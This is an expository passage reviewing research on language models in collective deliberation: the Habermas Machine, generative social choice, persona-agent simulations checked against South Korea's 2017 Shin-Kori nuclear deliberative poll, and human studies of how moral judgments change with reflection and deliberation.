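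W = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the function favours the least satisfied members. At α = 0 the score is the ordinary average, which the researchers call utilitarian. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it becomes the score of the unhappiest member, which they call Rawlsian. The choice can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that five members' predicted agreement is 7, 7, 7, 6 and 1 for statement A, and 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 for statement B:

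| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.6 | 4.8 | A |
| Geometric mean | 4.6 | 4.8 | B |
| Unhappiest member | 1 | 4 | B |
| Members who prefer it | 4 | 1 | A |

The last row shows the Habermas Machine's rule for two candidates. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that adding up scores assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and may reward those who exaggerate. The rule instead uses rankings, which don't show how much the fifth member dislikes A.

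In Bakker and colleagues' experiments, however, changing the welfare function had no reliable effect on the group's average or lowest agreement. Perhaps the 16 candidate statements rarely differed as much as A and B do, or the predictions were too imprecise to identify one that would suit a particular dissenter.

In other tests, participants preferred the system's statements to those of an untrained language model more than 70 per cent of the time, and to the best opinion written by a human more than 65 per cent of the time. The system also clearly beat a version without the final ranking step. In another experiment, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out when generating a statement, and those members were more likely to dissent from it. This is some evidence against the worry that such systems only produce text that everyone finds agreeable, because what a member wrote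 affected whether the statement suited them.

Bakker and colleagues also had participants rate every statement twice in the same session. The appendix to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* reports that only 1,164 of the 1,687 people in the evaluations were consistent enough to keep, scoring at least 0.6 on a version of Cohen's kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement. The researchers took large differences between the two ratings as a sign of inattention, which seems fair when the ratings are minutes apart. But a real assembly can't discard a third of its members, so a reward model would probably predict its members' ratings less accurately than those of the participants who passed.

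### Standing in for a participant

In the Habermas Machine, people write their own critiques. In *Language agents as digital representatives in collective decision-making*, Jarrett, Pislar and colleagues (2023) trained language models to take over this role in a consensus-finding process like Bakker and colleagues'. They count a digital representative as successful if substituting it for the person leads to an equivalent outcome.

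This standard is easier to meet than individual accuracy. In a 4–1 vote, a representative could vote against the view of the member it replaced and still pass, because changing any one vote would leave the winner the same. The test is strict only when the group is closely divided. If representatives replaced every member, no members would be there to notice the mistakes.

Polis is an online platform for large public consultations. Participants submit short comments and vote on other people's, and the software groups people who vote alike and looks for points of consensus. In a large consultation, no one votes on every comment, and most of the possible votes are missing. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small and colleagues (2023) experimented with using Anthropic's Claude to predict a participant's missing votes from those they had cast.

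Filled-in votes can make consensus look stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose 70 out of 100 people would agree with a comment. A model that always predicts the more popular answer is correct for 70 people, but its predictions show unanimous support. A model that is correct for 80 per cent of the people on each side predicts "agree" for 56 of the 70 who agree and 6 of the 30 who don't, which puts support at 62 per cent. The second model is more accurate about both individuals and the total, but it makes the public look more divided than it is.

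### A guarantee that depends on the predictions

A single group statement may not represent a minority's views at all. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that instead produces a short list of statements representing a population's views proportionally. This proportionality is mathematically guaranteed if the models' predictions are correct.

Suppose a procedure must choose five statements to represent 100 people, so that each statement represents 20 people. It first looks for the statement that 20 people would rate most highly, judging each candidate by its 20th-highest rating. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, then repeats the search with the remaining 80 people, continuing until everyone has a statement.

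The procedure guarantees that no 20 people are overlooked as a group. On a seven-point scale, for example, there can't be 20 people who would all rate some other statement at least 6 but who each rate their assigned statement below 6. Suppose there were such a group, and consider the first of its members to be assigned a statement. All 20 were still waiting at that point, so the procedure could have chosen the statement that they all rate at least 6. The statement it did choose must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating of at least 6. Everyone assigned to that statement, including this member, rates it at least 6, which contradicts the assumption.

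The proof uses people's real ratings, but the system has to predict them. If any prediction might be wrong by up to half a point, the guarantee weakens by a full point. It then rules out 20 people who would all give another statement a 7 while rating their own below 6, but not 20 who would all give the other statement a 6.5 while rating their own below 6. The guarantee depends on the largest error, so a model with excellent average accuracy could still fail a small group whose views it misjudges. The guarantee also requires the search to find the best statement that anyone could write, and nobody can verify that it has. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves versions of the guarantee for searches that are only approximately right, and for lists with a limit on their total length.

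In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people said that a list of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. Five statements can express more views than one, so this figure isn't comparable with the endorsement rate for a single group statement.

### Is predicted assent agreement?

Some critics think the Habermas Machine's designers misunderstand the purpose of deliberation. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the philosophy of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. He thinks people come to understand each other's values through the friction of face-to-face argument. He points out that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another, so it can't rule out that the machine just found wording that participants would endorse,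 creating an "illusion of consensus". People may also endorse a statement less critically because they believe a machine is neutral.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández makes a related argument based on democratic theory. He argues that the design overrates agreement, keeps participation private, and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. He adds that a language model also generated the questions, so it partly set the agenda.

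An example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random illustrates the critics' objection. Three participants were asked whether to lower speed limits. One said yes, because slower driving would reduce pollution and deaths, and the other two were broadly content with the current limits. The resulting statement was that current limits are appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of fast driving, including pollution. The first participant could reasonably endorse this as a fair account of the discussion, since it includes their concern, and still think that it gives the wrong answer.

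Tessler and colleagues accepted in the original article that an endorsement may mean only this. In the later paper, first presented at a workshop in April 2025, Tessler, Evans and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they believe it. Common ground can therefore include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They say that the machine's outputs are proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject. They concede that private mediation loses the trust and empathy that can develop when people meet in person, but say that it also frees people from the pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

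The reply answers the charge that the machine invents agreement, at least for small groups, because every statement that a group adopts has won a vote among its real members. But it doesn't show that endorsing a statement amounts to reaching a shared verdict on a moral question. The system's designers don't claim that its predictions are evidence of what a group has concluded.

The critics' worry becomes more serious as predictions replace votes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents divided among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would produce statements of common ground for each table, then for clusters of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. People could inspect the statements at each level. But if 30 per cent of residents hold a view and are spread evenly, they are outnumbered at every table, and their view could disappear at the first stage. Tessler,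 Evans and colleagues also warn that a machine optimising for endorsement in a very large group might produce short, bland statements.

The reward model may also be less accurate for some participants than for others. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that language models can be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. If the model's predictions for one member are no better than random, that member's preferences don't affect the simulated election, even though the voting rule counts everyone equally. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, which would also provide an ongoing record of how often the reward model is wrong.

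## Simulated deliberation tested against a real deliberative poll

The Habermas Machine still needs real people to write opinions and vote on its statements. A simulated deliberation replaces them with persona agents, which argue with one another while researchers record how their positions change. If this worked, a government could preview the outcome of a deliberation for far less than the cost of a deliberative poll. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on South Korean data from national surveys and a 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors.

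They argue that such a simulation has to meet two conditions. Before any discussion, opinions must vary across the agents' demographic groups as they do in the population. During the discussion, the agents must respond to one another in ways that affect their conclusions. A change of position isn't enough to meet the second condition, because an agent might have changed its position without hearing from anyone.

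The researchers ran six models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They report the most detail for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol.

### The agents' opinions before discussion

The team took 640 personas from a collection of fictional Koreans based on census data, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each persona had a short life story. The agents chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, and the team compared their answers with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each.

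The share of GPT-6-sol's personas preferring an option differed from the public's share by 31 percentage points on average, and the other five models had average errors of 23 to 31 points. For example, almost all of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred flexible work for parents to a higher cap on parental-leave benefit, compared with 61 per cent of the public. Predicting an even split on every question would have been off by only 9 points on average, because the public's shares all lay between 51 and 70 per cent.

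Adding life stories to the personas did not reduce the error. GPT-6-sol's error was 41 points with no persona, 30 with only demographic details, and 31 with the full profile. The personas were also no better than chance at reproducing the direction of differences between groups. In 110 comparisons, such as whether men or women were more in favour of a policy, they matched the real direction 49 times and reversed it 51 times.

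People had answered longer questionnaires, most of which asked them to rank several options, so the researchers also gave GPT-6-sol the original questions. The gap was about as large. On three of these questions, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people matched in the same way.

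These personas contained much less information than Park and colleagues' agents, which were given a real person's interview or survey answers. The survey results are therefore a reason for caution about agents built from demographics and an invented biography, but they may not apply to agents given a person's views on related issues.

### Debates and sealed monologues

Jang and colleagues ran each debate with six agents, three for each position. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds, after reading everything said so far. Before the debate and after each round, they privately asked every agent which position it was closer to.

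The simulated debates looked like deliberation. Between 35 and 50 per cent of GPT-6-sol's agents changed position. Two other language models classified 70 per cent of turns in the first round, and 94 per cent in the third, as responding to a specific earlier point. Agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate.

The researchers then ran the same agents in a "sealed monologue", in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns. The table compares the final positions of GPT-6-sol's agents. Every room started evenly divided. The eighth question is missing because too few personas took one of the positions to form an evenly divided room.

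| Position | After debate | After monologue | Real public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before growth | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Use stronger penalties before voluntary efforts | 42% | 33% | 54% |
| Adapt to climate change before expanding renewables | 99% | 100% | 70% |
| Develop renewables before recycling technology | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Expand childcare before improving the curriculum | 93% | 97% | 58% |
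| Support families with tax benefits before cash | 1% | 1% | 56% |
| Loosen income limits on housing loans before reserving homes for families | 95% | 93% | 53% |

For five of the six models, the average final count in a room differed by less than half an agent between debate and monologue. The difference may have been slightly larger for the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash.

These results do not show that the agents ignored one another. When nearly everyone in the monologues ends on one side, a debate has little room to produce a different total. Other agents did make a difference on the question about penalties, where the agents were most divided. On that question, the debates and monologues differed by 1.2 agents per room more than two runs of the same monologue did, compared with 0.32 across all the questions. Jang and colleagues also did not test the monologue on people, who may persuade themselves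 of a view while writing alone.

Much of the agents' movement seems to have depended on what they had written themselves. Asking GPT-6-sol's agents the same question again without a discussion changed 16 per cent of their answers, but left the rooms close to an even split. About half of GPT-6-sol's agents changed side after a discussion, but almost none did when the prompt for their first turn included one line restating their starting position. Across all six models, that line reduced the share that changed side from between 40 and 50 per cent to between 0 and 27 per cent. In one test, agents opened by arguing for an assigned side, and none of them left it. When the researchers hid the agents' own turns from the final survey, 47 per cent did.

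A small difference in the prompt can determine whether half of a simulation's participants change their minds or hardly any do. A reader couldn't detect this from the transcripts, because simulated rooms in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on justification, respect and responsiveness as rooms in which 47 per cent did. These scores are rough, since two human annotators agreed only slightly more than chance on how well a turn was justified. What people say in human discussions can be more informative. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed at a deliberative poll predicted how their group's opinion shifted, especially when they justified it well.

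### Drift towards a model's own stance

One explanation for the monologue results is that each agent drifts towards an answer the model already tends to give. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, found such drift in debates between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a "Default" agent with no party. They repeatedly asked the agents to rate their views from 0 to 10 and treated the Default agent's answers as the model's own bias.

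When the Default agent leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side moved much of the way from its original position. The two partisans tended to converge near the middle when the Default agent leaned neither way. They drifted towards the model's bias even when the Default agent was absent. The main results come from GPT-3.5, but *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found a similar pattern in several models, including versions of Llama and Gemma. Republican agents gradually moved towards the neutral position, while Democratic and neutral agents changed little.

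Jang and colleagues' figures suggest that the agents do not always end up at the model's own stance. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol always chose renewables over recycling technology, but only 12 per cent of its personas did so, and 25 per cent of agents did at the end of the debates. On climate strategy, the model chose adaptation 1 per cent of the time without a persona, but 97 per cent of its personas chose it, as did 99 per cent of agents at the end of the debates. On both questions, the agents started evenly divided and moved towards the answer that most of the personas had given in the survey. That answer can differ from the model's default and from Korean citizens' views.

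Starting positions often had little effect on the outcome. On the childcare question, groups of six GPT-6-luna agents ended unanimously in favour of expanding childcare even when all six had started against it. It would be surprising for a real group to reverse a unanimous position with nobody present to argue the other side.

### The Shin-Kori poll

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to stop construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. By then the reactors were 28.8 per cent complete, and the public was divided, as Isozaki (2018) describes in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*. Moon's government set up a committee to run a deliberative poll and said it would follow the result.

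According to VnExpress's *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*, the committee's surveys included phone interviews with 20,006 people. Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, reports that the committee invited 500 people to take part, and 478 of them attended an orientation in September. They received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter from each side and met for a final session from 13 to 15 October.

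The panel of 471 recommended finishing the reactors by 59.5 to 40.5 per cent (Associated Press, *South Koreans recommend gov't complete 2 nuclear reactors*, 2017). Moon accepted the result and asked people who had supported his pledge to accept it too (World Nuclear News, *South Korean president accepts public decision*).

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from individual records of the first survey, which the committee had released. They chose the records to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age, but gave each agent only the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six.

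The table gives support for resuming construction as a percentage of those who chose a side. In the last column, the prompt for each agent's first turn also contained the side its respondent had chosen in the first survey.

| | At first | After information | After discussion | After monologue | After discussion, told first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
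| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

After the ordinary debates, a majority of agents in all six models favored halting construction, so a government relying on any of the models would have received the opposite of its citizens' recommendation. The agents' opinions also changed too much. Support for resuming fell by 18 points during Qwen-3.8-flash's debates, while the panel's support changed by 0.1 points during its three-day session.

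The no-change baseline predicted 57.0 per cent and missed the final share by 2.2 points. The debates missed it by 10 to 29 points. This comparison favours the baseline, because the agents in the ordinary debates didn't know their respondents' first answers. But the agents in the last column knew them and still missed by 5 to 16 points.

Even that improvement involved little forecasting. When the prompt gave agents a different side from the one they had chosen after reading the summaries, 88 to 100 per cent of them ended on the side they were given. Much of the remaining error probably comes from agents whose respondents had been undecided, since the prompt gave those agents no side.

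The agents were better at predicting which groups would be more in favour. The researchers compared groups by sex, age, region and party, and found 21 pairs whose support in the first survey differed by more than 5 points. The models put 17 to 21 of these pairs in the right order, much better than the fictional personas did. Knowing the respondent's party may have helped. The agents' level of support within each group was still off by an average of 10 to 32 points, depending on the model.

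### The undecided third of the panel

The panel's share looks almost constant because it counts only people who had chosen a side. Jang and colleagues report that 35.8 per cent of the panel were undecided in the first survey and 3.3 per cent after the final session. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming therefore rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 per cent. At least 32 per cent of the panel must have changed their answer.

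Most of the undecided participants made up their minds during the three-day session. Their number fell from about 130 to about 13, according to *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019). The share in favour of resuming barely changed because the newly decided participants split in about the same proportion as those who already had an opinion.

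The no-change baseline does much worse when undecided people are counted. It predicts that 35.8 per cent will still be undecided, so about 32 per cent of its predicted answers would have to change to match the final result. Jang and colleagues also asked the agents a version of the question that let them reserve judgment. After the debates, 13 to 29 per cent of the agents' answers would have had to change, so every model beat the baseline.

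That advantage is less impressive than it sounds. A forecaster who assumed that everyone would pick a side, and that the undecided would split like those who had already decided, would have predicted 57 per cent for resuming and 43 per cent for halting. Only 3.5 per cent of that forecast would have to change to match the actual result. The agents correctly predicted that most people would make up their minds, but were wrong about which side they would choose.

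This is only one poll, and simple rules won't always work so well. Opinion shifted substantially in the 2011 poll on aid to North Korea, for example. A model might be most useful in cases like that, but the Shin-Kori poll doesn't test whether these agents can predict a large shift, because the panel's split between the two sides hardly changed.

Neither measure reflects why people chose as they did. The Associated Press reported that a little over half the panel wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power even after finishing the two reactors. Isozaki infers that many participants saw resuming construction as a practical choice because the country couldn't switch to renewable energy immediately. A forecaster could therefore predict the vote correctly but misread it as public support for nuclear power.

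### Source labels and a renamed plant

Jang and colleagues tested whether agents gave less weight to one another's arguments by giving each agent an argument against its current position and varying only who the argument was attributed to. The table shows the percentage of agents that switched to the argument's side.

| | Agent's own last turn | No source | Expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
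| GPT-6-sol | 93 | 75 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT-6-luna | 92 | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 43 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 85 | 42 | 16 | 11 |

The researchers emphasise that agents discount what other participants say. People might do the same, and might reasonably trust an expert more than a stranger, but the study has no human results for this test. The low figures for experts are harder to explain as sensible caution, because in every model, attributing the argument to an expert made it less persuasive than leaving it unattributed. The first column fits the monologue results. If the prompt indicates that an agent has already argued for the other side, the agent nearly always adopts that side.

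Another possible problem is that the models had learned about the Shin-Kori poll in training. When asked directly, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The researchers therefore renamed the plant Garam, removed the date, replaced the names of nearby places and reran the simulation. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real final share, and three were further away.

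Jang and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the outcome doesn't explain the mismatch, which seems right. But the original results may have made the models look more accurate than they were. When the plant was renamed, GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45 to 19 per cent, and Claude Haiku 5.5's from 37 to 20. The real name may have moved some models' answers towards the known result, although the missing date and places could also have affected them.

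The real panel had three days of expert presentations, questions and moderated discussion, while each simulated agent had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters and spoke only three times. A longer simulation with better materials might be more accurate. The agents also knew only five facts about the people they represented. Because the committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, the researchers could compare only group shares and could not measure how well the agents predicted changes in individuals' opinions.

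All the debates concerned Korean policy questions. Park and colleagues' best agents used Claude Opus 5.5, but Jang and colleagues used that model only to judge transcripts, so they did not test agents with a stronger model and richer records. Switching off the reasoning may matter less, since longer reasoning did not improve Park and colleagues' agents.

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments for people to read, rather than to forecast opinion. The agents produced varied reasons for both sides. But the researchers had no record of the public's arguments to compare them with, so they couldn't tell whether the agents had missed reasons that matter to real people.

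### Moral verdicts from groups of models

The Korean questions mix moral values with facts about costs and risks. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) studied more purely moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to push one person to their death to save five. Earlier experiments had found that people judge such sacrifices more acceptable in groups than alone. The researchers call this a utilitarian boost, after utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

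The experiment covered six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model first rated the dilemmas alone on a scale from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the model then discussed the dilemmas for six rounds and tried to agree. For dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. For indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that will kill someone, ratings did not change significantly. All six models shifted in the same direction, although GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three.

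This is the most favourable comparison with human deliberation here, since the models' judgments shifted in the same direction as people's. But a model could reproduce the human shift for a different reason. A group may accept more sacrifices because it cares more about the people who will be saved, or because it cares less about the rule against killing. The second change might also make the group more willing to break a rule when nobody benefits, but the first should not. A model that matched people on the standard dilemmas could therefore fail to match them when breaking a rule benefits nobody.

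Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study by Rokosz and colleagues, which found that human groups changed their judgments only because they gave more weight to consequences. To test whether this was also true of the models, Keshmirian's team used dilemmas that vary separately whether an act has the best outcome and whether it breaks a moral rule. Averaged across models, groups became significantly more favourable only to acts that had the best outcome and broke no rule. The team considers this similar to the human pattern.

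GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best outcome, while Llama 3.3 reportedly became more favourable even to some choices with the worst outcomes. These explanations for individual models are less certain than the overall shift, because the paper describes both positive and negative coefficients as moves towards utilitarian judgments.

The researchers also took the human results from earlier studies instead of running new groups of people on the same material, so they can compare the direction of the two shifts but not their size. Because the models that worked alone did not write for six rounds, the extra writing could have caused some of the change. A good check would be to use Jang and colleagues' sealed monologue and have a single model reflect on each dilemma for six rounds with no other copy in the conversation.

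## How human moral judgments change with reflection

Forecasting what people would conclude after reflection is only useful if reflection changes their conclusions. If it rarely does, a baseline that predicts no change will be hard to beat, and asking people once may be enough. Psychologists have tested individuals who think for a few minutes, and deliberative polls measure how views change in groups that talk for hours or days.

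### A few minutes of thought

In 2012 Paxton, Ungar and Greene had participants read about adult siblings who have consensual sex, followed by a strong or a weak argument that this was morally acceptable. They reported that the strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had extra time to reflect. If reflection generally made people more responsive to good arguments, a forecaster could predict considered judgments by working out which arguments are strong.

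The result has not replicated. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two repetitions with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect on the argument. Among 347 students, neither the argument's strength nor the extra time affected how acceptable they found the siblings' behaviour. Among 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was no larger for those who had two minutes. Both samples were considerably larger than the original. (A modest effect could still exist. With 717 people in four groups, the margin of error on the difference between the two advantages is about 0.3 standard deviations.)

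The story may also be a poor test of reasoning. It presents the siblings' behaviour as harmless, but *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* found in three studies that people tended not to believe it was harmless. Someone who rejects the premise has little reason to accept an argument that depends on it, however long they think.

In another experiment in the 2012 paper, people took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short maths problems whose obvious answers are wrong, before judging moral dilemmas. This seemed to make their verdicts more utilitarian. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two further failures to reproduce the paper's findings, from 2018 and 2023. In the 2023 attempt, taking the test first did not make verdicts more utilitarian.

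Thinking about reasons may have the opposite effect. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* compared 121 students who thought about their reasons with 128 who relied on intuition. The first group's answers depended more on whether an act broke a moral rule, which would usually make people less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The direction of any change may therefore depend on what people think about, so a forecaster needs to know more than whether they will reflect.

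### Reading reasons for the other side

Time alone may not change people's moral judgments much if they have nothing new to consider. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and then chose again.

People changed their decision more often after reading only opposing reasons than after reading only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Whichever reasons they read, they were more likely to keep their decision than to change it, so a baseline that predicts no change did well. The first decision accounted for most of the variance in the final one, and people's evaluations of the reasons accounted for relatively little.

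Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably. Stanley and colleagues see this as biased evaluation and think it partly explains why so few people changed their minds. But people who chose an option because of the reasons for it would give the same ratings without any bias. Having people rate the reasons before they choose would help distinguish the two explanations.

Research on moral dumbfounding, in which people stand by a verdict that they struggle to justify, also records verdicts before and after a challenge. *Just wrong?* reports 13 such comparisons, covering several scenarios in four non-Western samples. In 12 of them, the share of participants who called the act wrong changed by less than 5 percentage points. In the other, it fell from 30 to 19 per cent. These are net changes, so they don't show how many participants changed their verdicts.

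Even when people change their answers, reflection may not be the cause. The kidney studies found that people often contradict themselves when they answer the same question again. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* had people judge the same dilemmas three times, and found that most changes between the first two sittings did not last until the third. Participants who said they had changed their minds after more thought or discussion accounted for only a small proportion of the changes.

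### Philosophers who had to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether professional philosophers' years of thinking about moral questions make their judgments depend less on how a case is presented. Their study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

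Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was the familiar switch case, in which diverting a runaway boxcar kills one person instead of five. In the other, someone saves the five by either pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar or pulling a lever that drops a person into its path.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions of the case. They had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and could then take as long as they liked. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other half.

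Participants rated the switch case at 3.2 on average when they saw it first, and 4.2 when they saw it after the push or the drop. The order also affected whether they gave both cases the same rating:

| Participants | Cases | Same rating when switch came first | Same rating when switch came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Switch and push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone | Switch and drop | 46% | 70% |
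| Philosophers specialising in ethics | Either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | Either pair | 42% | 52% |

Philosophers showed about the same order effects as everyone else. Ethics specialists appear to have been more affected than other philosophers, though that difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue were no less affected.

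The instruction to reflect changed people's answers. Of those who received it, 39 per cent gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of the rest. But the instruction did not detectably reduce the order effects, even though the sample was large enough to detect quite a small reduction. A model could therefore predict that reflection makes people distinguish more between the cases, but it would also need the order of the cases as an input.

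Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that wording also affected philosophers' choices. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 of 800 people for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers took the gamble. When it described them as lives saved, 32 per cent did. Again, the instruction to reflect made no detectable difference.

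The researchers did not ask participants to reconsider both cases together, as a philosopher comparing them normally would. They did ask at the end about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In their 2012 study, the share of philosophers who endorsed this principle was 62 per cent or 46 per cent, depending on the order of the cases. This time the shares were 59 and 62 per cent, with no detectable effect of order. This failure to replicate is slightly encouraging, because it suggests that an order effect on particular cases need not carry over to a person's general principles.

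The way the scenario was presented still influenced philosophers' views on some principles. Their views on whether it matters if harm is done face to face depended on whether they had read the push or the drop version of the scenario.

A minute or two is little time to overcome a habit of thought, but longer study can evidently change moral views. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* compared students taking a moral philosophy course with students taking other courses, and found that the philosophy course changed students' judgments on issues such as abortion and eating meat. A course is closer to extended reflection than any of the experiments above, but it also exposes students to a teacher's choice of arguments and to one another's opinions.

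### Shifts in deliberative polls

Deliberative polls give people more time and information than most of these experiments do. Their results vary widely, from the almost unchanged averages in Manchester to the large shift in the 2011 South Korean poll, but significant net changes are common.

Deliberation also helps people form an opinion, as it did for most of the undecided participants in the Shin-Kori poll. *Beyond Polarization* describes an online poll that Meta ran with Stanford University in 2022. The share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 per cent among people who deliberated, but only from 9.4 to 7.6 per cent in a control group that answered the same surveys without deliberating.

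In both polls, participants answered the second survey right after the final session, so the results do not show whether the changes lasted. Testing that would require a later survey of both the deliberators and the control group.

### Opinion mixing

*Beyond Polarization* proposes a new measure called opinion mixing, which is how much deliberation changes the order of participants when they are ranked by support for a proposal. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If their ratings rise to 3, 6 and 9, the average has changed but there has been no mixing, because the order is the same. If the ratings instead become 6, 5 and 8, there has been some mixing, because the first person now supports the proposal more than the second does.

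The measure is Kendall's τ (tau), which is the number of pairs of participants that stay in the same order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. A lower τ means more mixing. In the first example, all three pairs stay in order, so τ is 1. In the second, two stay and one swaps, so τ is 1/3.

| Poll | People who deliberated | Control group | τ, deliberators | τ, control group |
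|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, on safety in virtual worlds (71 questions) | 6,342 | 6,101 | 0.248 | 0.296 |
| 2023, on generative AI (44 questions) | 1,529 | 1,094 | 0.327 | 0.385 |

The values of τ are medians across the questions. Deliberators had a lower τ than the control group on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023.

The difference between the groups is also small. Among people who deliberated, 38 per cent of pairs swapped places (τ = 0.248), compared with 35 per cent in the control group, who only answered the survey twice (τ = 0.296). In 2023 the figures were 34 and 31 per cent. In both cases, the control group showed over nine tenths as much reordering as the people who deliberated. The topics may partly explain this, since few people would have had settled views on how to moderate virtual worlds. Without the control group, it would have been easy to attribute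 all the reordering to deliberation.

Deliberation had a less consistent effect on how much people disagreed. In the control group, the variance of opinions fell on nearly every question. Among the 2022 deliberators, it rose on 39 per cent of questions and fell on the rest. *Beyond Polarization* cites a review of eighty papers, which found that about as many reported that deliberation increased polarisation as reported that it reduced it.

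The researchers studied a third event, held in 2021 with 617 participants from American colleges and universities, to find out which features of a discussion are associated with changes of opinion. GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated 6,232 statements from 116 groups for support, justification and novelty.

The best predictor of how a group's opinions changed was how supportive its statements were. If one group's statements about a proposal were neutral on average and another's were halfway between neutral and supportive, the second group's average opinion would be expected to shift 0.8 points further in favour on a scale from 0 to 10. This link was about three quarters as strong among participants who said nothing on the topic. It was stronger in groups that justified their statements better, but the novelty of the statements made no detectable difference.

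This pattern would support predicting opinion change from the arguments people hear. However, the researchers could not rule out that participants had changed their minds while reading the briefing material and then said so in the discussion. The results for people who did not speak make this less likely to be the whole explanation, but the briefing could still have changed everyone's opinions, with the speakers' statements reflecting that change. The models also rated "justification" by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, so a vivid but misleading anecdote could score well.

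### Poll shifts as a yardstick for language models

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use changes of opinion in deliberative polls as a standard for judging how language models influence their users. They reason that people disagree about which way a model should move opinion, but may accept deliberation as a fair way for opinions to change. If conversations with a model shift opinion the way deliberation does, that is some evidence that the model's influence is benign.

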